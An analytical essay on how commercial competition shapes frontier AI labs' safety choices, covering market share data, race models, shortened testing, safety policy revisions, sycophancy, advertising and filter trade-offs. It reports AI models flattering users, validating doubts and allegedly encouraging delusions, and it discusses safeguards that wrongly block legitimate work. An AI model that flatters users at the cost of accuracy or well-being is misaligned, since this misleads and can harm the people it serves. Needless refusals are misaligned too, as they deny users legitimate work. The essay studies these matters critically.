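Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* explains that developers connect their program to OpenRouter once and can then swap models without rewriting it. They still have to check that the new model handles their instructions properly, but that may take only days. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that the startup Lindy moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and that its chief executive said the switch saved millions. David Hsu, who runs the software company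 Retool, told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 models were the main reason Retool now mostly uses OpenAI. He estimated that Retool spends about 20% less than it would with Anthropic.

In *State of AI*, a study of OpenRouter's traffic for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Aubakirova and Midha (2025) found that users switch when a model lets them do something new and then don't switch back. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI lost more than half of the share it had gained since January but kept the rest, which only partly fits this finding.

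OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, however. Its data mostly cover AI startups, with some older technology companies and large enterprises, and companies that sign up for a model-switching service are probably more willing to switch than most. It is also small. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualized revenue in July at $140 million. If that came from its fee of about 5%, customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it on all companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of over $100 billion that summer.

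Other trackers show different results. On Vercel, a platform that passes requests on to many models, Anthropic received at least 61% of spending in every month from December 2025 to August 2026 (TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Among large companies that pay for models by the token, Anthropic had 55% of spending and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Some investors told Reuters that GPT-6 was no great threat to Anthropic because large companies take a long time to replace a supplier.

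OpenAI's revenue is the best check on whether its business customers behaved like OpenRouter's. If they all had, a fall from 60% to 35% in the two labs' share of spending would have cut its business revenue by about 40%, or roughly $10 billion a year, unless total spending had grown. Its run rate instead stayed at $50 billion, so most of its customers evidently didn't leave, though enough of them can leave for a lab to notice.

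New customers may matter more to the labs than customers who switch, since first-time buyers have no supplier to leave. Among companies on Ramp buying AI tools for the first time, Anthropic's share of spending rose from 40% in early December 2025 to 73% by mid-March, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). A lab that is behind for one quarter can miss a large share of that quarter's new customers.

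### What a week of testing costs

Suppose a new model would add $10 billion to a lab's annualized revenue soon after its release. Each week of delay would then cost the lab about $190 million in sales, or about $160 million in gross profit at Anthropic's reported gross margin of 85%. For comparison, OpenAI's run rate rose by about $20 billion in the quarter that ended with the release of GPT-6, though price cuts and other products contributed.

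A lab that delays a release never recovers the lost revenue if a rival's next model will displace the new one on a date the lab can't change. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so a model has about 26 weeks of strong sales. Four more weeks of testing would use up about 15% of that time.

A delay loses a lab less revenue when it is short of chips, as Anthropic was in the first half of 2026, because it couldn't have served all the extra customers. Releasing a weak model also costs revenue. OpenAI's revenue stalled around the release of GPT-6.2, and a better model a month later might have earned more. Commercial pressure therefore gives a lab reason to test whether customers will like a model, but much less reason to test for dangers that would mostly hurt other people and might never show up.

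### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitive pressure affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins.

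The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

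Take three teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, none of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all three choose full safety, each wins a third of the time and there are no disasters. Now one team considers cutting its safety by 0.1:

- Its chance of winning rises by 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5 percentage points. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so it gains 0.05.
- In the third of races it would have won anyway, it now risks a disaster 10% of the time, which costs 0.1 × ⅓, or about 0.033.

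Each team gains by cutting safety, so all three do it, and then cut again. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. The cuts stop at a safety level of ⅔, where the next cut would gain a team 0.05 × ⅔, or 0.033, the same as it would lose. Each team still wins a third of the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to one in three.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), capped at 1, which is full safety. Each team is less careful when there are more teams, because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose from being reckless if it does.

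Armstrong and colleagues also modeled how information affects safety. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams stay fairly careful and weak ones take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.3, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level at least 0.3 lower. When the leader's level is 0.3, the runner-up would have to go down to zero, which makes disaster certain, so it doesn't try. The leader therefore settles at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose full safety without being overtaken.

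The table applies the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than skimping on safety in deciding who wins (a large µ), extra teams lower the risk. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

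### How well the model fits today's market

Today's labs are closest to the right-hand column. They publish test scores for each new model, and anyone can look up spending on OpenRouter. OpenAI began working on a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved one, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Leads are also short. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that even open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average (TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*).

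Anthropic and OpenAI have traded the lead in business spending and both earn tens of billions of dollars, so the model's assumption that the winner takes everything fits badly. A lab that loses one release loses far less than a team that loses the race in the model. The labs also compete again every few months, and a lab that has fallen behind may behave differently from one that is level with its rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired volunteers who chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. A game between volunteers is weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it suggests that a lab that has just lost customers is worth watching.

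*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the race model hurts every team equally. That may be right for a loss of control over AI, but it is wrong when an AI model leaks customers' data, because the lab responsible loses the most business. *To regulate or not* (2019) covers a race in which the careless developer bears the risk itself, which is closer to the data leak case and gives a lab more reason to be careful. In both versions, the teams consider only their own losses and ignore harm to everyone else.

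*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single race of Gan's earlier model with a contest over time. In the new model, three labs divide their computing between research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating programmers to surpassing human scientists. When the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%.

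Those numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make labs race that fast, so the paper doesn't measure how strong the contest really is. It does give a reason why the contest matters. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger explain why labs would forgo a month of delay that lowers the hazard by only 0.75 points. If labs really do race at that speed, something much stronger must be driving them.

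Gan also finds that labs slow down if they all publish their research findings at once, while Armstrong and colleagues find that more information makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close gives a lab a reason to hurry, but if the lab already has everything the rival has, there is no lead to compete for.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Some testers had less than a week with the reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The sources blamed the shorter testing on pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors.

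OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Both sides therefore agreed that testing had got shorter but disagreed about whether it had got worse, which can't be determined from the number of days. Automation can save time by running thousands of prepared questions overnight, but it can't speed up the work of people looking for behaviour that nobody thought to prepare a question about. The GPT-4 tester's two months suggest that time mattered for that work.

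The motive is harder to establish than the shorter schedule. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its staff. GPT-4o launched one day before Google's annual developer conference, which makes a commercial motive likely but doesn't show that longer testing would have found anything.

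### Clauses about competitors

Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In the new version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

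Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that their safeguards might depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had already written in a footnote to its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did too.

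There is a decent argument for such clauses. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects few people by refusing the same requests, and it loses customers whose legitimate work its filters block. But several labs may keep weakening their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three labs have safeguards that score 10. One drops to 6, and the other two drop to 7, which is still "more protective". The first lab loses the customers it had gained, so it drops to 5, and the others can then go to 6. The rule allows every step. OpenAI's requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully should prevent this, but the company itself decides what counts as meaningful while it is losing customers.

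### Anthropic's revised safety policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to go on training more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It replaced this promise on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under it, the company must publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

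Anthropic gave several reasons. Testing had proved too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had not moved towards regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were nearly impossible for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, also cited competition, telling TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead.

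Why competition mattered remains in dispute. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the world will be less safe. Critics can answer that Anthropic, which investors had just valued at $380 billion, also had a lot of money at stake in the decision. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so the policy isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test is whether Anthropic will give up sales when it can still keep up in research, for instance by holding a finished model back from customers.

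The race model partly supports Anthropic's account. In the earlier example of three teams with safety levels of ⅔, if one team returns to full safety while the others stay where they are, its chance of winning falls sharply, from 33% to 19%. The overall chance of disaster also falls, from 33% to 27%. In Gan's model, too, one lab's restraint brings only part of the benefit of a common rule. Neither result supports the stronger claim that stopping alone would achieve nothing.

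Chris Painter of METR, which ran the programming trials described earlier, had read a draft. He welcomed the promise of public risk reports but told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The remaining promise to delay also depends on Anthropic judging itself to be in the lead, and in a market where the lead changes every few months, a company can nearly always find some measure on which it is behind.

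### A new model before the share sale

On September 19, 2026, Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its initial public offering to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Astra had taken about 13% of the business AI spending that Ramp tracks, compared with 8% for Claude Fable, and prospective investors were asking whether Anthropic was losing its lead. One week earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down.

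Reuters's sources said that Anthropic was considering launching a model before the share sale, and one said that it was still evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision. They didn't say that it had moved a date forward or shortened any tests, although people have retold the story as Anthropic rushing a release. Anthropic declined to comment. It began releasing the Claude 5.5 models before the end of the month, and may have been discussing those, but no public evidence shows what it would have done without Astra or the IPO.

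Rival AI companies tend to release models close together. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, at the same price and with fewer of the false alarms that had annoyed customers. On the day Fable 5.1 launched, OpenAI announced that Astra was coming and that its strongest hacking abilities would at first be limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. Stan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* notes that within two weeks in June, both companies published warnings about the speed of AI, released their most powerful models and filed confidentially to go public.

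Two labs that each release something every month or two will often do so at about the same time by chance, so close release dates alone are weak evidence of a race. Labs also don't always yield to competitive pressure. Business Today reported that OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because the model fell short of the company's safety standards.

### Using AI to keep up

In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which means having AI do the research that produces the next AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic also warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without such limits, according to TechCentral.ie.

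In September, Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, did 26% of the work of researching and developing the company's new models, up from nothing in February (Ámbito's *Anthropic considera lanzar un nuevo modelo de inteligencia artificial*). The figure is Anthropic's own and depends on how the company divides research into tasks.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic warned that AI's contribution to its research could carry progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also said that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

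Warnings like these should be discounted somewhat, because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly so that investors can't later sue over one they left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an IPO expert who calls such lists common. The statement about the business plan deserves more weight, because a company has no legal reason to tell investors that it will fall behind unless it automates its own research, and investors can hold it to that strategy afterwards.

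Anthropic has also said it won't slow down alone. In June it backed a pause in AI development only if several well-funded labs near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz found the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators working inside the company but wants the other limits on speed to apply to everyone. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House on September 29 requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't meet that condition. In Gan's model, each lab therefore gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

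Faster research also increases the share of each development cycle spent on testing. If a lab tests each model for eight weeks and a new generation arrives every six months, testing takes up a little under a third of the cycle. If AI cuts the cycle to three months, the same eight weeks take up more than 60%. The lab then has to speed up its tests as much as its research, test models while it is still training them, or let customers wait while a rival sells its own model.

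## Pressure to please users and paying customers

Commercial pressure also affects how a model behaves after release. A lab can find out within days whether users liked an answer but may never learn whether it was good for them. This favours flattering answers. Businesses complain more about safeguards that block legitimate work, and a lab can respond by improving its filters or loosening them.

### How users' reactions shape a model

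OpenAI described how it updates the models in ChatGPT in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Staff first train the model on example answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

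Training can produce a flattering model even if nobody at the lab wants one, depending largely on how much weight user approval gets. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total and quality for the rest, the candid answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.72. If approval counts for 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.71. The two tie at 20%.

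Users' reactions also influence which version of a model is released. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version. It looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers they prefer, and how they use the product. A company that keeps choosing the version people like best could end up with a more flattering model even if it never trained on user ratings.

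Business customers react more slowly, by renewing a contract or spending less on tokens. The lab can't tell from a cancelled contract which answer annoyed the customer, so specific complaints probably influence the model more.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished on Friday. The new version's answers flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

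In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, on May 2, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The account doesn't describe a test that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much the click-based signal contributed.

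The launch decision is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The company launched despite the testers' doubts because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

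A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the decision. The test was meant to find out whether people liked the new version, and apparently they did. Adding more users would have made that result more certain, but it would not have shown whether the answers were good for them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI evidently acted on some of this, since *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the company's documentation for GPT-5 describes a training signal aimed at sycophancy. The promise to block launches is harder to check, because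 the public rarely hears about versions that users liked but the company held back.

### Experiments on flattery

People often trust a flattering model more, even when it makes their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Their first draft (2025) also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum had blamed the poster, the models on average took the poster's side 51% of the time.

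The draft also describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers set the chatbot either to affirm people's actions about as often as commercial models do, or not to affirm them. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and they were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

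Users may not notice the flattery. Participants found the flattering and objective answers equally neutral, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) reports separate experiments in which people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A lab that asks users whether its model is biased could therefore get the wrong answer.

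The preference also appears when people can compare chatbots directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In the paper's three-week experiment, people who talked with an affirming chatbot about personal matters ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who talked with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people as before.

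Two experiments with newer models suggest that the preference has a limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had about 400 people use it to discuss policy questions or improve an email. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the model gave the right one 82% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% if told to flatter. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one.

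Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a similar limit with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Their 1,500 participants made decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some after talking to a chatbot. People found an extra-flattering version slightly less useful than the ordinary one and were slightly less likely to want it again. The researchers also tested 54 other models, all of which favoured the user's first inclination, but sycophancy hadn't clearly risen since 2024.

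These results suggest that a lab following its ratings has little reason to make today's models more flattering, but has a reason not to make them more candid. Keeping GPT-5.4-mini at its ordinary level of flattery means giving up 22 points of accuracy when a user pushes back. How much this matters depends on the task, though, since people who got feedback from the accurate version didn't write better emails.

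Flattering advice can also be better than no advice. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested gave 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it, yet talking to it moved people away from that inclination and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the opposite. This doesn't contradict the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. Personal conflicts may also differ from investment decisions, because the chatbot gets only one side's account of a conflict.

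Flattery has sources other than commercial feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that in Anthropic's early preference data, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models and found that most of it was present before any preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

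Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame for flattery than users' tastes. That seems right for the open models, but ChatGPT, unlike them, also learns from the clicks of a huge number of users. The example answers in the earlier training stage can also come from existing models, so users' preferences may have entered the data that way. The finding also doesn't rule out flattery that comes from choosing the most popular version in an A/B test.

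### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives a company another reason to keep people talking, because more conversations mean more places to put ads. OpenAI published its advertising rules in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) on January 16, a little over three weeks before the first ads appeared. Under these rules, ads must not influence answers, and OpenAI must label them and keep them separate. The company says it doesn't sell conversations to advertisers, doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust above revenue.

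OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9 with adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI said it would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics during the test. Free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

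By the end of August the advertising business had tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The $3 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI reported in December is still based on Cyber Monday alone. Gupta quotes Friar, the finance chief, as saying it would "take a bit for that to become a steady run rate."

OpenAI told investors it expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, when it expects to have 2.75 billion weekly users, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The run rates it has announced imply less than $1 billion of advertising revenue this year. The 2030 projection is about $36 per weekly user. Today's 1.2 billion users bring in about $2.50 each at the Cyber Monday pace, so revenue per user would have to rise about fourteenfold.

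OpenAI's ad revenue could grow through higher prices, more ads per conversation, or longer and more frequent conversations. Ad prices fell by more than half in the first nine weeks. If they stay low, OpenAI will need more ad views from each user, which puts pressure on its rule about time spent. A lab could follow that rule literally and still train models on a related measure, such as how often people return, with much the same effect.

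OpenAI's president, Brockman, told staff on December 3 that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. The new target, "time-discounted revenue", counts future income but gives it less weight the later it arrives. This could discourage flattery if users eventually tire of it and leave, since the company would lose their future spending. But free users also count for more under this target if they see more ads. Brockman told staff to resist business pressures that get in the way of the company's mission.

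Anthropic attacked ads in chatbots in its first Super Bowl campaign, according to Mint's *OpenAI's ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it risked little by criticizing ads, though the criticism may still be right. OpenAI reported in March, after about six weeks of ads in one country, that ads had not affected its own measures of consumer trust.

Some planned ad formats will make the separation between ads and answers harder to see. OpenAI has said that users may soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying, and it is looking for "more native" ways for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Outsiders could test whether answers stay independent of ads by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts and ad-free paid ones, then checking whether the answers on free accounts mention advertisers' products more often.

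The European Union now has some power to check how OpenAI handles ChatGPT's risks. On August 31 it made ChatGPT the first chatbot designated as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act, its law on online services, and gave OpenAI four months to comply. OpenAI must identify and reduce risks, including those to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

### The state lawsuits of 2026

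Yang and colleagues connect sycophancy with lawsuits over reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Florida has since sued OpenAI, in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

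OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The allegation about delusions resembles OpenAI's admission that its GPT-4o update validated users' doubts and reinforced negative emotions. But that admission covers a few days in April 2025 and doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed any particular person.

OpenAI's commercial interest in children is also less direct than its interest in adults, because it shows no ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors. But it can still show ads to a 14-year-old it mistakes for an adult.

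### Safeguards that interrupt paying customers

Business customers can lose money when a safeguard stops legitimate work. A security team has to study attacks to defend against them, and a hospital's questions about a virus may resemble those of someone making a bioweapon. Agents make such false alarms more disruptive because a job can involve many calls to the model. If a filter wrongly stops one call in 1,000, a job with 1,000 calls has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. If it wrongly stops one in 2,500, the chance falls to 33%.

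In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It warned customers that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop users' tasks. The same month, Anthropic promised fewer interventions in its updated Fable, Axios reported. Medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

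The contrast doesn't show that Anthropic's model was less protected. Anthropic was cutting back from a level that customers found excessive, so Fable could have 60% fewer interventions than before and still have more than Astra. Neither company's statement gives enough information to compare the two models' intervention levels.

Customers had also complained about Anthropic's initial requirement that businesses using Fable let it store their data so that it could check for misuse. Storage helps because an attacker can split a plan into harmless-looking requests over several days, and a filter that checks one request at a time may miss the pattern. But a law firm or a bank may have promised its own clients that nobody else would keep their information. In September Anthropic introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data, much like one that OpenAI had recently previewed.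 Anthropic could test whether this works as well as storage by running the same simulated multi-day attacks through its old and new systems and publishing how many each one caught.

### Better filters or looser ones

A better filter and a looser one can produce the same drop in interventions. The table uses invented numbers to compare an old filter with two possible replacements, each of which intervenes 60% less often. It assumes that customers send a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

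| | Old filter | Better filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped, of 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Legitimate requests stopped, of 999,000 | 10,000 | 3,460 | 3,760 |
| All interventions | 10,900 | 4,360 | 4,360 |

Customers would hardly notice the difference between the two replacement filters, but the looser one lets through 400 harmful requests, four times as many as the better one. Because harmful requests are rare, nearly all interventions are false alarms, so the total number of interventions is almost useless for measuring how much harm the filter stops.

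Commercial pressure therefore works mostly on one kind of mistake. Customers complain about false alarms straight away, while the victims of a harmful request that gets through may not be customers at all and may never learn which model the attacker used. (Business buyers do care about their own security, which pushes the other way.)

To show which kind of change it made, a lab would have to run the old and new filters on the same requests and publish the share of harmful requests and the share of legitimate requests that each one stopped. The harmful set should include attempts by skilled people to disguise what they want, since a filter can catch every crude request and still miss these. If the new filter stops the same share of harmful requests and a smaller share of legitimate ones, it is an improvement.

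The lab would also have to say whether it had changed its definition of harm. If it decides that a certain kind of security question is now acceptable, it will intervene less often, and its tests may show no loss because they now count those questions as legitimate. That policy change can be sensible, but it doesn't mean the filter has improved.

Anthropic's percentages count only interventions, so they are consistent with either column of the table. Axios wrote that the company was trying to "dial back some safeguards", which sounds more like the looser filter. But the 85% drop in interventions on medical and biology questions could also come from a filter that is better at distinguishing harmless questions, such as a nurse's, from dangerous ones.

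### Customers who break the rules

Anthropic attributes 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue to customers who break its terms, which gives it a financial reason to enforce those terms slowly. At the company's reported gross margin of 85%, those sales brought in $1.4 billion to $2 billion of gross profit over nine months, equal to a third to a half of its adjusted operating profit for the period.

Enforcement would probably cost less than that. When a lab is short of chips, as Anthropic was in the first half of the year, cutting off one customer frees capacity for another. And if many of the rule-breakers are rival labs, as Mint suggests, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them, because they use its product to build competing ones.

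The estimate is a poor measure of danger, because a rival copying Claude's answers may spend millions while someone planning a cyberattack spends $50. More useful figures would be the number of accounts Anthropic closed for each kind of violation, how long each account had been active and how much its owner had spent. These would show whether Anthropic gives large customers more time than small ones before it acts.

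## What holds commercial pressure back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave up or postponed some revenue and cited safety or ethics as the reason. Both kept growing, and most of these decisions also benefited them commercially. These decisions are still the best evidence of how much revenue a lab will give up to be careful, because outsiders can at least roughly estimate the amount.

### Revenue that labs delayed or refused

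In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that its hacking ability was too strong for general release. About forty companies got access first, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical blog post. Early access was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Askayo (2026), in *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in early June, including power, water and healthcare companies. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone.

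Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months. If a new model adds $10 billion to annualized revenue, as in the earlier example, a two-month delay costs about $1.7 billion in sales. The real cost was probably much lower, because Anthropic was short of chips at the time, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter anyway.

Some critics think the warning was publicity, since calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises how good it is. But the ability was real. Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. According to Tech Trenches, the restriction also failed on the day of the announcement, when an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access.

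Anthropic turned down money more directly in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government blacklisted it in March on national security grounds. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other suppliers (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*).

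A federal court in California ruled on August 27 that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation, according to the summary of the order in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). The court closed the case, but a ruling like that doesn't oblige the department to buy Claude again.

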